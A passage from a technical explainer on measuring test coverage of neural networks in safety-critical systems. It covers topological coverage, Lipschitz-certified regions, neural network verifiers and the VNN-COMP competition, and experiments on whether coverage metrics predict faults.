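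Other tools have similar limits. The consortium behind the 2024 report for EASA tested academic methods and industrial tools on small datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks, including collision avoidance and inspecting aircraft for damage. It had identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, but found no method that isolated even a few of them. It concluded that all the methods "remain fuzzy" and require careful expert analysis, although it considered them useful for organising an assessment.

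### A Bayesian surrogate for driving tests

*Learning a Bayesian Surrogate Model for Measuring Test Coverage in Automated Driving Systems* (Greau-Hamard, Adjed and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper by some of the same researchers, measures test coverage with a learned probabilistic model instead of the holes in a complex. It was accepted for a computing conference in Madrid in July 2026.

A surrogate is a fast model that predicts the results of a slow system, such as a driving simulator. A Bayesian surrogate also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which usually grows with distance from the tests. A Gaussian process, a standard surrogate, shows how this differs from a fixed covering radius. The figures here illustrate the general technique, not the coverage measure in the 2026 paper. Suppose the uncertainty before any tests is a standard deviation of 1, and the system's results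 vary smoothly with a length scale ℓ of 0.25. After one exact test, the standard deviation at distance d from it is √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). This gives 0 at the test, about 0.38 at a distance of 0.1, 0.80 at 0.25 and 0.99 at 0.5.

With a covering radius of 0.25, an input at a distance of 0.24 from the nearest test counts as covered and one at 0.26 does not, although the surrogate's uncertainty is almost the same at both. The length scale plays a similar role to the radius, but the tester can estimate it from test results. The estimate can still be wrong. If the system fails abruptly in a small, untested part of the domain, a surrogate fitted to smooth results elsewhere may predict success there with too much confidence.

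## Linking covered regions to proof that requirements hold

A covered region supports a safety claim only if the network also behaves correctly between the tests. Let R be a requirement region, r the covering radius, N the network and q the postcondition. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- The tests are close to every required input: each x in R lies within r of some test.
- The network passes at the tested points: q(N(t)) is true for every test t in R.
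- The network satisfies the requirement everywhere: q(N(x)) is true for every x in R.

Homology helps establish closeness, and running the tests shows that the network passes them. Even together, these results do not imply that the network satisfies the requirement everywhere.

### A failure between the tests

The full 5 by 5 grid, which covers the unit square at a radius of 0.177, provides a counterexample. Suppose a network meets requirement B everywhere except inside a disc of radius 0.05 centred on (0.875, 0.625), the middle of a cell in B's strip. The four nearest tests are each 0.177 from the disc's centre and so 0.127 from its edge. All the tests pass, every input is within 0.177 of a passed test, and the homology shows complete coverage, yet the network fails on 3.1% of the strip. The figures for the grid and the small network in this section are calculated from the definitions, not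 taken from published results.

Each of the 16 cells could contain a disc like this. A network subject to one requirement over the whole square could then violate it on 12.6% of the square, with the same coverage and test results. A denser grid would still leave room for discs, but smaller ones.

Real networks also fail very close to inputs they classify correctly. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) tested a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard images. Each image consists of 37,632 numbers, and changing an average of 4.85 of them was enough to change the network's answer. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

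Changing one pixel moves an image less than slightly brightening the whole picture does, as with the distant pedestrian in the earlier example. A covering radius large enough to connect an image to a slightly brighter copy would therefore also include the one-pixel failure.

### Margins and Lipschitz constants

To get from passed tests to the whole region, a tester needs a limit on how quickly the network's behaviour can change. Let m(x) be the safety margin at input x, the amount by which the output exceeds what the requirement demands. If the margin is positive, the network meets the requirement. Suppose that for any two inputs x and y at distance d(x, y),

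|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y).

The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. If a test has margin m, an input at distance d from it has a margin of at least m − Ld, which is positive when d is less than m/L. The inputs closer than m/L to the test therefore form a certified region, a set of inputs on which a property of the network has been proved.

With L = 4, the inputs farthest from the grid are 0.177 away, so certifying them requires a margin above 4 × 0.177, or about 0.707. The table shows how much of the square the tests certify if they all have the same margin.

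| Margin at every test | Certified radius | Share of the square certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 78.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 95.1% |
| Just above 0.707 | Just above 0.177 | 100% |

The failure disc is possible even when every test passes with a margin of 0.5. The margin has to fall from 0.5 to zero over a distance of 0.127, a slope of about 3.9, which L = 4 allows. If the margins differ, each test has its own certified radius, and a test with a large margin can cover some of the area left uncertified by a neighbour with a smaller margin.

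In the two-unit camera network from the earlier example, the output s = a − b must be at least 0.15. The steepest slope of s within the unit square is √5, or about 2.24, which is the smallest valid L. The test at (0.85, 0.5) gives s = 0.5, a margin of 0.35, so its certified radius is 0.35/√5, or about 0.157. This radius covers the whole box around the test, whose corners are 0.112 away. One test and a value of L therefore prove the requirement for the whole box, whereas interval bounds could do so only after splitting the box in two.

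Finding a valid L is the hard part. A simple upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. For this small network, the result is about 3.70 instead of 2.24, which reduces the certified radius to 0.095 and leaves the corners of the box unproved. In a network with many layers, the excess from each layer multiplies, and the certified radius may become too small to be useful.

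Estimating L from samples has the opposite problem. If all 25 grid tests have a margin of 0.5, the steepest slope between any two of them is zero, even if every cell contains a failure disc. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that most pairs of images give small values, such as 1 to 2, which makes the large ones difficult to find. A sampled value can show that a proposed L is too small but not that it is large enough.

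### Covering a requirement with certified regions

A tester can also avoid using L by giving a verifier a region around each test. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in that region. Many verifiers use abstract interpretation. A verifier may prove the property, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

If the certified regions C₁, …, Cₙ together contain R, then every input in R lies in some Cᵢ, where the requirement is proved, so the network satisfies the requirement everywhere in R. Adjed and colleagues combine topology with formal methods. One way to do so is to use the same complexes and boundary conditions as before, but with certified regions instead of balls of an assumed radius.

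Suppose a verifier certifies that the requirement holds within a radius of 0.05 around each of the 25 tests. Nine of these discs lie wholly inside the square, 12 are half inside and four are a quarter inside, so their combined area inside the square equals 16 full discs, or 12.6% of the square. The same share of B's strip is certified. The tests cover the square at a radius of 0.177, but the requirement is unproved for the other 87.4%. Based on area alone, at least 128 discs of radius 0.05 would be needed to cover the whole square, and a regular arrangement of 225 would be enough.

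Verifiers often work with boxes, which, unlike discs, can fit together without gaps or overlaps. Twenty-five boxes extending 0.125 in each direction from the tests fill the square exactly, while discs need a radius of 0.177 to cover it. If every pair in a group of such boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a common point, so a complex built from pairwise overlaps is exact, without the false triangles of the Rips complex.

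The tester must also check which property the verifier has proved. A common one is local robustness, which means the network's answer stays the same throughout a region. A network that misses a pedestrian in one image and in every similar image is locally robust around that image. Robustness therefore supports the requirement only if the network's answer at the test input is correct and that same answer is correct throughout the region.

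According to *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023), engineers can check a network against a mathematical specification of what it should do, if they have one. If they don't, formal analysis can still show whether the network's outputs are stable when its inputs change in defined ways.

Some methods give a weaker guarantee than proof. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) accepts a box as safe if n random samples from it contain no violation. If less than a share R of the box were safe, the probability of finding no violation would be below Rⁿ. With R = 0.99, 299 samples are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of a box is unsafe. For that confidence to hold for 1,000 boxes at once, each box needs about 983 samples. Random samples would probably find the failure disc, which fills 12.6% of its cell, but boxes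 that the method accepts could still contain much smaller failures.

### Safety coverage with hyper-rectangles

An earlier metric, safety coverage, also connects tests to proof. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes how it divides the input space into hyper-rectangles (boxes in any number of dimensions) and requires a test in each. Full coverage only shows that every input is close to a test, since a box can contain both a passed test and a failure. It becomes a proof if the boxes are small enough that a correct result at the test rules out an error anywhere else in the box.

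The metric comes from Wicker and colleagues, who give conditions for such a proof in the region around one image. Their grid consists of images that differ from the original by whole multiples of a step τ in each value. They require that if any input within τ/2 of a grid image is misclassified, the grid image is misclassified too. If the search finds no misclassified grid image, the region contains no misclassified input. For a network with Lipschitz constant ħ and a minimum confidence gap ℓ between classes, they state that τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ is small enough to meet the requirement on grid images.

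This result has two weaknesses. The first is that the neighbourhoods of the grid images may not cover the region. Wicker and colleagues measure the distance τ/2 by adding the changes in all the values. In two dimensions, the centre of a grid cell differs from each corner by τ/2 in both values, so it is τ away, twice the permitted distance. The neighbourhoods fill only half of the region in two dimensions, and only 1/3,628,800 of it in ten. Measuring distance by the largest change in any single value closes these gaps, provided the Lipschitz constant uses the same distance.

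The other weakness concerns ℓ, which Wicker and colleagues define as the smallest change in confidence between any two inputs that the network puts in different classes. Two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close, and a continuous network then gives them almost the same confidence. Over a continuous input space, ℓ therefore shrinks to zero, and no positive τ is small enough. They suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but these may not include the inputs closest to the boundary. The m/L rule avoids this problem by using the margin at each test.

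The computation is also impractical for whole images. The search by Wicker and colleagues has roughly 10⁶⁰ possible states for small images and about 10⁴⁷⁰ for the larger photographs in ImageNet. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses safety coverage as an example of a criterion too strong to be practical, and neuron coverage as one that is too weak. It describes reaching 100% safety coverage as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The 2019 version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, describes this only as difficult.

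### The effect of dimension

The number of certified regions needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs. A ten-dimensional ball of radius r has volume π⁵r¹⁰/120. For r = 0.05, this is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, so covering a unit cube takes at least 4 × 10¹² balls. Certifying that many at one millisecond each would take about 127 years. The actual number of balls is higher, because they have to overlap to leave no gaps.

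The table also shows what happens to a grid with five values on each axis.

| Dimensions | Balls of radius 0.05, at least | Boxes extending 0.05 each way | Farthest input from the grid | Margin needed if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 100 | 0.177 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1,910 | 1,000 | 0.217 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 608,000 | 100,000 | 0.280 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 4 × 10¹² | 10¹⁰ | 0.395 | 1.58 |

In ten dimensions, the grid has 9.8 million tests, but certifying the whole cube still requires a margin above 1.58 at each one. This is impossible if the output is a probability, because the margin cannot exceed 1.

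Testers don't have to cover parts of the cube that real inputs never reach. The constraints in the VerticalCAS study removed 60% of the combinations as impossible, but the same reduction here would still leave at least 1.6 × 10¹² balls. Reducing the number of dimensions helps much more. If the ten parameters always vary together so that the inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface, a few hundred balls might be enough, depending on the surface's area. The tester then needs evidence that real inputs lie on that surface, because the proof does not cover inputs elsewhere.

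Using larger certified regions also reduces the number needed. Increasing the radius from 0.05 to 0.25 divides the minimum number of balls in ten dimensions by 5¹⁰, leaving about 411,000. The regions do not have to be equal in size or centred on tests. A verifier can try to prove a large box and split it only where the proof fails, so most of the computation is spent on inputs where the margin is small. How much computation this saves depends on how large a region verifiers can prove.

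### What current verifiers can handle

The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The networks have between 100 and 138 million parameters, and between one and 1.2 million inputs. These ranges include any problems that no tool solved.

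A large network does not imply a large region. The region descriptions in the following table come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the same benchmarks appeared again in 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The whole square from −2 to 2 on each axis |
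| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Sets of aircraft states, defined by ten properties |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 in each value of an image |
| VGG16, image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image |

A problem with two inputs can cover the network's whole stated domain, whereas the image problems cover only small neighbourhoods of individual images. For the vision transformers, it would take about 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ boxes of the stated size to fill the space of all possible images. Each proof therefore covers a tiny fraction of that space, although most of the images in it would look like noise. The benchmark's designers also made the transformers much smaller than usual, with two or three layers, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

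Proof time is another limit. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, some proofs took days and others did not finish, while the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Terrier considers full verification of ACAS Xu possible in theory but notes that it faces the combinatorial growth typical of formal methods. The vision-transformer problems have a limit of 100 seconds. At 100 seconds per region, one machine could attempt 864 regions a day, and the ten billion boxes in the ten-dimensional example would take about 32,000 years.

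Verification is more practical for systems with few inputs and a precise specification. Terrier describes an industrial study of a system that monitors anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms. Engineers used formal methods to identify the domain in which the system met its specification and to demonstrate its robustness to realistic disturbances in the input data.

The word "verified" also covers results of different strengths. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, searches for the extremes of a network's output and may report that a property holds without proving it. Two other tools can use methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. Rounding in computer arithmetic can affect even a formal proof. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing counterexamples to violate the input limits slightly, because one tool could receive credit for refuting a property that another had proved.

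Verifiers can also have bugs. The competition includes a benchmark in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof is probably faulty. Such checks are becoming more important as developers use AI to write verifiers. In two months, a team from Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to build vibecheck, which came second in 2026. Anyone who relies on a certified region therefore needs to know which tool produced it and what kind of guarantee it gives.

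### From latent space back to real inputs

Verifiers can prove properties over larger regions when there are fewer inputs, so some researchers verify a network over a small set of parameters that generate its input images. This works well when a disturbance has an exact formula. For example, if every pixel brightens by the same amount b, a proof over a range of b applies to every image that the formula produces for values in that range.

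More complicated changes require a learned generator G, which turns latent variables z into an image. The verifier treats G and the network N as one larger network. One competition benchmark uses a distance and four latent variables to generate a picture of a vehicle ahead. Another generates the camera image for an aircraft taxiing system from the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables. The verifier then handles five inputs in the first benchmark and four in the second, instead of thousands of pixels.

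A proof for every z in a latent region Z applies to the images that G generates from Z. To extend it to every real input x in R, a tester needs two further conditions:

1. For every x in R, some z in Z generates an image G(z) within distance ε of x.
2. The margin at every generated image is greater than Lε, where L limits how quickly the margin changes between images.

The margin at x is then at least m(G(z)) − Lε, which is positive. With L = 4 and ε = 0.05, every generated image must have a margin above 0.2. A verifier may be able to prove the second condition. The first concerns how well the generator represents the real world, which nobody can prove from the network alone. A tester can measure the error on a sample of real images, but this gives only statistical evidence for conditions like those in the sample. If the training images contained no snow-covered signs, the generator may never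 produce one.

Latent coverage metrics such as MCC and IDC use an encoder to map each image to a point. The m/L rule cannot certify anything from distances between these points if two images have the same encoding but the network has different margins on them. The margin would then change over a distance of zero, which no finite L allows. Before using the rule, a tester must show that the encoder keeps every detail that affects the margin.

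The same problem arises with text. The competition's safeNLP benchmark represents sentences as points with 30 coordinates. For each sentence, its designers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing all their points. The task is to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. Such a proof covers all the generated rewordings, but the box may leave out other sentences with the same meaning and include some with a different meaning.

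## Checking whether higher coverage finds more faults

Many requirement regions are too large to verify by proof, so testers have to rely on individual tests. They may assume that a test set with higher coverage will find more faults. Researchers can check this assumption by experiment, but they first have to decide what counts as success. A metric can detect a gap, predict accuracy or help reveal a fault, and it may do only one of these well.

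A test set can miss a fault even when the metric correctly detects no gap. In the earlier example, the network fails only inside a disc of radius 0.05 that lies between the tests of the 5 by 5 grid. The perfect pass rate is close to the network's true accuracy of 99.2%, but the tests do not reveal the fault. We can prove mathematically that homology detects gaps, but we need experiments on real networks to find out whether closing those gaps reveals faults.

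### What a fair experiment needs

The experiment should count distinct faults, because many failures can have the same cause. If a network misses pedestrians in dark coats at night, a test set with 50 such images produces 50 failures but reveals only one fault. Developers would learn more from a smaller number of failures with different causes.

All the test sets also need to be the same size. With the same faulty network, 25 random tests have an 18% chance of hitting the failure disc, 50 have a 33% chance and 100 have a 55% chance. Larger random sets also cover more of the square. Mixing sizes would therefore make coverage correlate with faults even if the positions of the tests made no difference, and the number of tests alone would predict faults too.

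Researchers should at least compare a topological coverage metric with random test selection, since a metric that finds no more faults than chance is not worth computing. They should also compare it with simple measures of diversity, which may find as many faults without any topology.

Finally, the researchers must evaluate the metric on faults they did not use to tune it. A topological metric has several settings, including the distance, the radius and the latent space. If they tried 20 independent settings that had no real connection to faults, there would be a 64% chance that at least one produced a statistically significant correlation at the usual 5% level.

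### When random tests do better than a grid

The figures in this example are calculated from the definitions, not from published results. Suppose a network fails inside one disc, placed at random wholly within the unit square. The table compares the chance that the 5 by 5 grid hits the disc with the chance that 25 random tests do.

| Radius of the failure disc | 5 by 5 grid | 25 random tests |
|---|---|---|
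| 0.05 | 8.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 44.2% | 55.0% |
| 0.125 | 78.5% | 71.6% |
| 0.177 | 100% | 92.4% |

At a radius of 0.177, the grid covers the whole square, while 25 random tests leave about 13% of it uncovered on average. Yet the random tests are twice as likely to find the smallest fault. Sixteen of the grid's 25 tests are on the edges of the square, where they cannot hit a small disc inside it. The grid does better only when the faults are nearly as large as the spaces between its tests.

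Whether higher coverage finds more faults therefore depends on the faults' location and their size relative to the covering radius. If faults were more common along the edges of the domain, where conditions are extreme, the grid would do better. A single experiment with one radius and one kind of fault cannot settle the question.

A limited literature search found no study that applies a fair experiment of this kind to topological coverage. A survey by Ballester and colleagues lists work on a related outcome, including a 2021 study by Birdal and colleagues that uses persistent homology of a network's training weights to bound its generalization error. This error is the difference between the network's performance on training data and on new data. Such a bound concerns accuracy and does not help a tester decide which of two test sets will reveal more faults. The available evidence on faults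 comes from studies of other metrics.

### Diversity, neuron coverage and distinct faults

The most relevant experiment comes from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who used six combinations of image dataset and network. For each combination, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They checked whether, among sets of the same size, those with higher scores contained more faults.

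To count faults, the researchers described each image that a network got wrong by its visual features, its correct label and the network's answer. A clustering algorithm grouped similar mistakes, and each cluster counted as one fault. The networks had between 85 and 187 faults by this definition.

The researchers checked the clusters by retraining two of the networks on 85% of the images in one cluster, then testing them on the rest of that cluster and on other clusters. If the mistakes in a cluster shared a cause, retraining should correct most of the remaining ones but fewer of those in other clusters. For the first network, average accuracy rose from zero to 67% within the cluster and to 28% on the others. For the second, the figures were 69% and 30%. These results support the idea that clusters represent different faults, although the improvement on other clusters suggests that some causes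 overlap.

Counting faults this way affected the result. In preliminary experiments, the researchers used the share of wrong answers instead and found that it did not correlate significantly with either diversity or coverage.

The best predictor was geometric diversity, which measures the volume spanned by the images' feature vectors. If V is a matrix with one row of features for each image, the score is

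G = det(V Vᵀ).

For example, two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. If the second image had features (0.9, 0.1) instead, it would be much more like the first, and the score would be only 0.01.

The researchers compared this score with the standard deviation of the features and with seven coverage metrics that use the network's activations. Two of the seven measure surprise coverage, which depends on how much the activations for a test differ from those for the training data. The table shows how often each score had a positive, statistically significant correlation with the number of faults.

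| Measure | Significant positive correlations |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 of 30 |
| Seven activation-based coverage metrics, combined | 18 of 210 |

None of the seven metrics reached significance in more than five of its 30 comparisons, and one of the two surprise metrics never did. Chance alone would produce about five positive, significant results in the 210 comparisons, so the metrics may contain a little information about faults, but far too little for a tester to rely on. Usman and colleagues similarly concluded that many structural metrics do not vary with a test set's ability to detect defects.

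Even geometric diversity correlated only modestly with the number of faults. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 for four of the six combinations. A more diverse set was therefore somewhat more likely to contain more faults, but many diverse sets contained fewer than less diverse ones.

All 30 results were significant, which is also surprising, because with 60 test sets a true correlation of 0.31 would reach significance only about two times in three. The results may not be independent of one another, which would make them weaker evidence than they appear. An independent replication would be valuable.

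The study also used the same image network, VGG-16, to extract features for both the diversity score and the fault clusters, which could give geometric diversity an advantage over metrics based on the tested network's activations. To check one form of this problem, the researchers clustered all the test images, including those the networks got right, and counted how many of these clusters each test set had images in. In eight comparisons, the correlations between this count and the number of faults ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and none was both positive and significant.

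They intended this as a check on their main result, but the number of clusters reached is also a crude coverage metric. Topological coverage is more like this metric than like neuron coverage, because both topological coverage and the cluster count depend on which parts of a feature space the tests reach. The result suggests that tests can reach more groups of inputs without revealing more groups of failures. It covers only two networks, and if there were only a few clusters, most test sets would have reached nearly all of them.

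Geometric diversity cannot replace topological coverage in a small domain. The score is zero whenever there are more tests than features, so any three tests score zero if distance and illumination are the only features. It also uses no description of the domain or its requirements, and tests with a high score can still leave gaps in the domain.

### Evidence in favour of coverage metrics

*TEASMA* (2023) is more favourable about some of the same metrics. It compares adequacy scores with fault detection rates on many random subsets of the training data. It calls both kinds of surprise coverage promising for assessing tests, along with Input Distribution Coverage (the combinatorial metric in latent space) and mutation score (the share of deliberately altered networks that a test set can distinguish from the original).

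The Input Distribution Coverage result is more relevant to topology because that metric also measures how inputs fill a space. The result suggests that covering more combinations of latent features can be associated with finding more faults. However, if the subsets differ in size, some of the correlation will come from size alone, as in the example with 25, 50 and 100 tests. A tester should also check whether the association holds within each requirement region before using it for a safety claim.

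*TEASMA* builds a separate statistical model for each network to predict its fault detection rate from an adequacy score. This is more cautious than assuming that 80% coverage implies the same fault detection rate for every network. The same method could work for topological coverage, with the coverage score at a fixed radius as the input. But a relationship fitted to training data may not hold for operating conditions missing from that data, and those are often the conditions that coverage metrics are meant to help testers find.

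These studies are several years old and have been hard to repeat because metrics are difficult to compare in practice. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers usually release metrics as separate prototypes with different set-up and preprocessing requirements, and that some have no public code. The tool it presents runs neuron coverage, surprise measures, Input Distribution Coverage, coverage of decision boundaries and mutation scores through one interface. It has no topological metric, but developers can add metrics as modules. The paper describes the tool's engineering and does not report which metrics find more faults.

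### Neuron coverage and adversarial robustness

Researchers have also asked whether neuron coverage is connected to adversarial robustness, the ability to stay correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to an input. The hypothesis is that attacks exploit neurons that training seldom activated. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) tested this hypothesis in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* by training networks to increase coverage and then attacking them.

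They defined a new coverage score that is highest when each neuron's activations are spread evenly over its range. Unlike earlier scores, it changes smoothly with the network's weights, so a training algorithm can increase it directly. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained in four ways when attacked with projected gradient descent, which changes an image in small steps to increase the network's error.

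| Training method | SVHN (house numbers) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| Ordinary, plus coverage | 47% | 18% | 28% |
| On attacked images | 88% | 91% | 71% |
| On images from attacks that also increase coverage | 65% | 54% | 34% |

Adding coverage to ordinary training roughly doubled accuracy under attack, so the summary's statement of "no clear correlation" needs some qualification. But training on attacked images worked far better, and making those attacks also increase coverage reduced the benefit. Piat and colleagues concluded that coverage is a general aid to training, not a relevant measure of robustness.

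An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 82% of unchanged images correctly. When Piat and colleagues changed the images only to increase coverage, accuracy was still 81%. The normal attack reduced it to 13%, but when they modified the attack to increase coverage as well, accuracy fell only to 79%. Searching for new activation patterns therefore found almost no new failures, at least with the weight given to coverage in these experiments.

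This evidence is about neuron activations, and we can infer little from it about coverage of an input space. The attacks made tiny changes to known images, so most of the resulting failures would lie well inside the covering radius of an existing test, where topological coverage cannot detect them. The experiment doesn't address whether there are more faults in regions far from any test.

### Test suite Instance Space Adequacy

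Another metric resembles topological coverage more closely because it measures the area that tests occupy. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) presents this metric, Test suite Instance Space Adequacy (TISA), for simulated tests of automated vehicles. Each test is a driving scenario, and a failure might be a collision or driving too close to an obstacle.

1. Software groups similar features of the scenarios and takes one from each group to form a candidate set.
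2. It trains models to predict which scenarios fail, and keeps the set of features that gives the best predictions.
3. It projects the scenarios onto a plane, called the instance space, where the features and the test results should both change steadily from one side to the other.
4. It measures the area occupied by all the scenarios and the area dominated by failures.

The third step chooses the projection that minimises

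‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖².

Here F contains the selected features, Y the test results and Z the positions on the plane. The matrix B reconstructs the features from those positions, and C reconstructs the results. The first term is small when the plane preserves the features, and the second is small when the plane separates failures from passes.

Neelofar and Aleti report a strong correlation between TISA and the number of bugs found. The other diversity measures they examined had zero, weak or inconsistent correlations. The result lends some support to the idea that the region that tests occupy is related to the faults they find. It comes from whole-vehicle simulations, whereas most of the other studies used image classifiers.

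However, the test results Y help determine the plane on which TISA measures area, so the metric depends partly on the faults it is supposed to predict. The area dominated by failures depends on them even more directly, since a test set without failures has no such area. A stronger experiment would fix the projection using one group of scenarios and vehicle faults, then measure the area and count the bugs for a different group. The test sets would also need to be equal in size, because adding a scenario can enlarge the occupied area but cannot shrink it.

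*Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (2023) recommends the same family of metrics for generative AI. It explains that TISA also draws a mathematical boundary around the instance space to estimate coverage. Topological coverage with an explicit domain boundary works similarly, but homology can also count and locate separate gaps. Both methods can miss gaps that a projection hides, such as untested combinations involving rain when the projection discards rainfall.

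### Topology of unusual inputs and training data

Research from 2025 applies persistent homology to data in neural networks, but it measures outcomes other than the number of faults found. In *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) studied out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. They trained one ResNet18 network on handwritten digits from MNIST and another on images of objects from CIFAR-10, then used images from the related datasets EMNIST and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution inputs.

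They took each image's 512 features from the network's second-to-last layer, drew random batches of 150 images, and calculated how long connected pieces lasted as the distance threshold grew. They repeated this 50,000 times for each group. The table gives the range that contained the average lifetime in 95% of the batches.

| Network | Training images | Ordinary test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
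| MNIST | 1.00 to 1.12 | 1.00 to 1.11 | 1.30 to 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45 to 1.59 | 1.53 to 1.72 | 2.27 to 2.46 |

The unfamiliar images were clearly more spread out in the network's feature space. Loops lasted only a short time in every group, and their lifetimes overlapped too much to separate the groups reliably.

A high average lifetime does not show that a test set is adequate. For the connected pieces, it is the average length of the shortest links that join all the points. In the 5 by 5 grid, all 24 links are 0.25 long, so the average is 0.25. Spreading valid tests more widely would raise the average, but so would adding images from outside the domain. Datta and colleagues used the average to identify unfamiliar batches. They did not count distinct faults or check whether the tests filled a required region. Because the measure describes a whole batch, one dangerous input among 150 images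 might hardly change it.

A related paper, *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), applies persistent homology to the networks themselves. It also aims to recognise unfamiliar inputs. This can help determine when a system should hand over control, but it does not show which tests are missing.

Other researchers have used homology to judge training data. Ba, Abolhasani and Pan (2025), in *Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space*, fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify texts from five datasets. For each dataset, they made three training sets of 500 texts. One came from the half nearest the centre of the data, one from the half farthest out, and one from all the texts at random. They trained on each set three times.

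| Training set | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Effective number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central texts | 83.6% | 2.1 points | 376 |
| Outlying texts | 83.2% | 1.4 points | 291 |
| Random texts | 84.5% | 1.3 points | 331 |

The last column shows one of the study's several measures of diversity, which counts loops and gives more weight to long-lived ones. Ba and colleagues report that greater topological diversity tended to go with higher accuracy. But the random sets, which gave the best accuracy, were in the middle on this measure, and the differences in accuracy were no larger than the standard deviations. The evidence that homology predicts the quality of training data is suggestive at best.

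Even a strong result would not establish test adequacy, because it would measure how well a model performs after training on the data. A tester needs to know whether a set of inputs exposes faults in an existing network, and the best data for one purpose may be poor for the other. Training on outlying texts gave the lowest accuracy, but outlying conditions are often the ones safety testers most need to examine.

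The measure also doesn't depend on the size of the region that the data occupy, because it divides each lifetime by the total and so uses only relative lengths. Shrinking the 5 by 5 grid to a tenth of its width and moving it to one corner of the domain would leave almost the entire domain untested. The diversity scores would stay the same, because the 24 links would still have lifetimes equal to one another, as would the 16 loops.

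### A validation design for topological coverage

The camera system with two parameters is simple enough for a complete experiment. Suppose researchers have a simulator that produces one image for each combination of distance and illumination, with the rest of the scene fixed. Suppose they also have 20 networks with different weaknesses, some natural and some created by altering the training data or the network.

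1. **Find the faults.** Run every network on a fine reference grid of 101 by 101 settings, or 10,201 images. Join failed settings that are neighbours, including diagonal ones, and count each connected group as a candidate fault. Check a sample by retraining on part of one group, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did, and merge groups that turn out to have the same cause. Count the faults separately for requirement B and for each other requirement.
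2. **Separate tuning from evaluation.** Use ten networks to choose the distance measure and any other settings. Keep the other ten, including some types of fault that do not occur in the first group, for the final comparison.
3. **Create test sets of equal size.** Make 200 sets of 25 tests with each selection method, then repeat the experiment with 50 and 100 tests.
4. **Score every set at several radii.** With 25 tests, use covering radii of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25, and include the boundary of the domain. Record the number of open holes, the share of each requirement region left uncovered, and the smallest radius that covers the whole domain.
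5. **Count the faults found.** A test set finds a fault if at least one of its tests fails because of it. Further failures from the same fault do not add to the count.

The methods in the third step should include three baselines. The first selects tests at random, and the second uses a regular grid with a small random shift. The third, a diversity baseline, starts with a random test and repeatedly adds the setting farthest from those already chosen. For topological selection, the researchers could draw 100 random sets and keep the one whose last hole closes at the smallest radius. They should not keep the set with the fewest holes, because that would rank a set with one large gap above a set with two tiny ones.

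The diversity baseline is demanding because it picks the setting farthest from every existing test, which is also where topological selection would place a new test to fill the deepest gap. If topological selection finds no more faults than this baseline, its extra computation is hard to justify for choosing tests. Researchers should also check whether the number of holes helps predict faults once they know the uncovered share.

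Using 200 sets gives about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between a score and the number of faults found. With 60 sets, as in the study of geometric diversity, the chance would be about one in three. But more sets cannot make up for too few networks, because all sets run on one network share its faults. The researchers should therefore calculate the result for each of the ten evaluation networks and report how much it varies between them.

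Researchers should also report the results for each requirement. Suppose a network has ten faults, two of them in the region for requirement B. A test set that finds eight faults but misses those two has a higher total than one that finds six, including both, but the second set is better for a claim about requirement B. If topological coverage leads testers to more faults overall but not to more in B's region, the experiment does not support using coverage to predict faults for B, although coverage could still identify where tests are missing.

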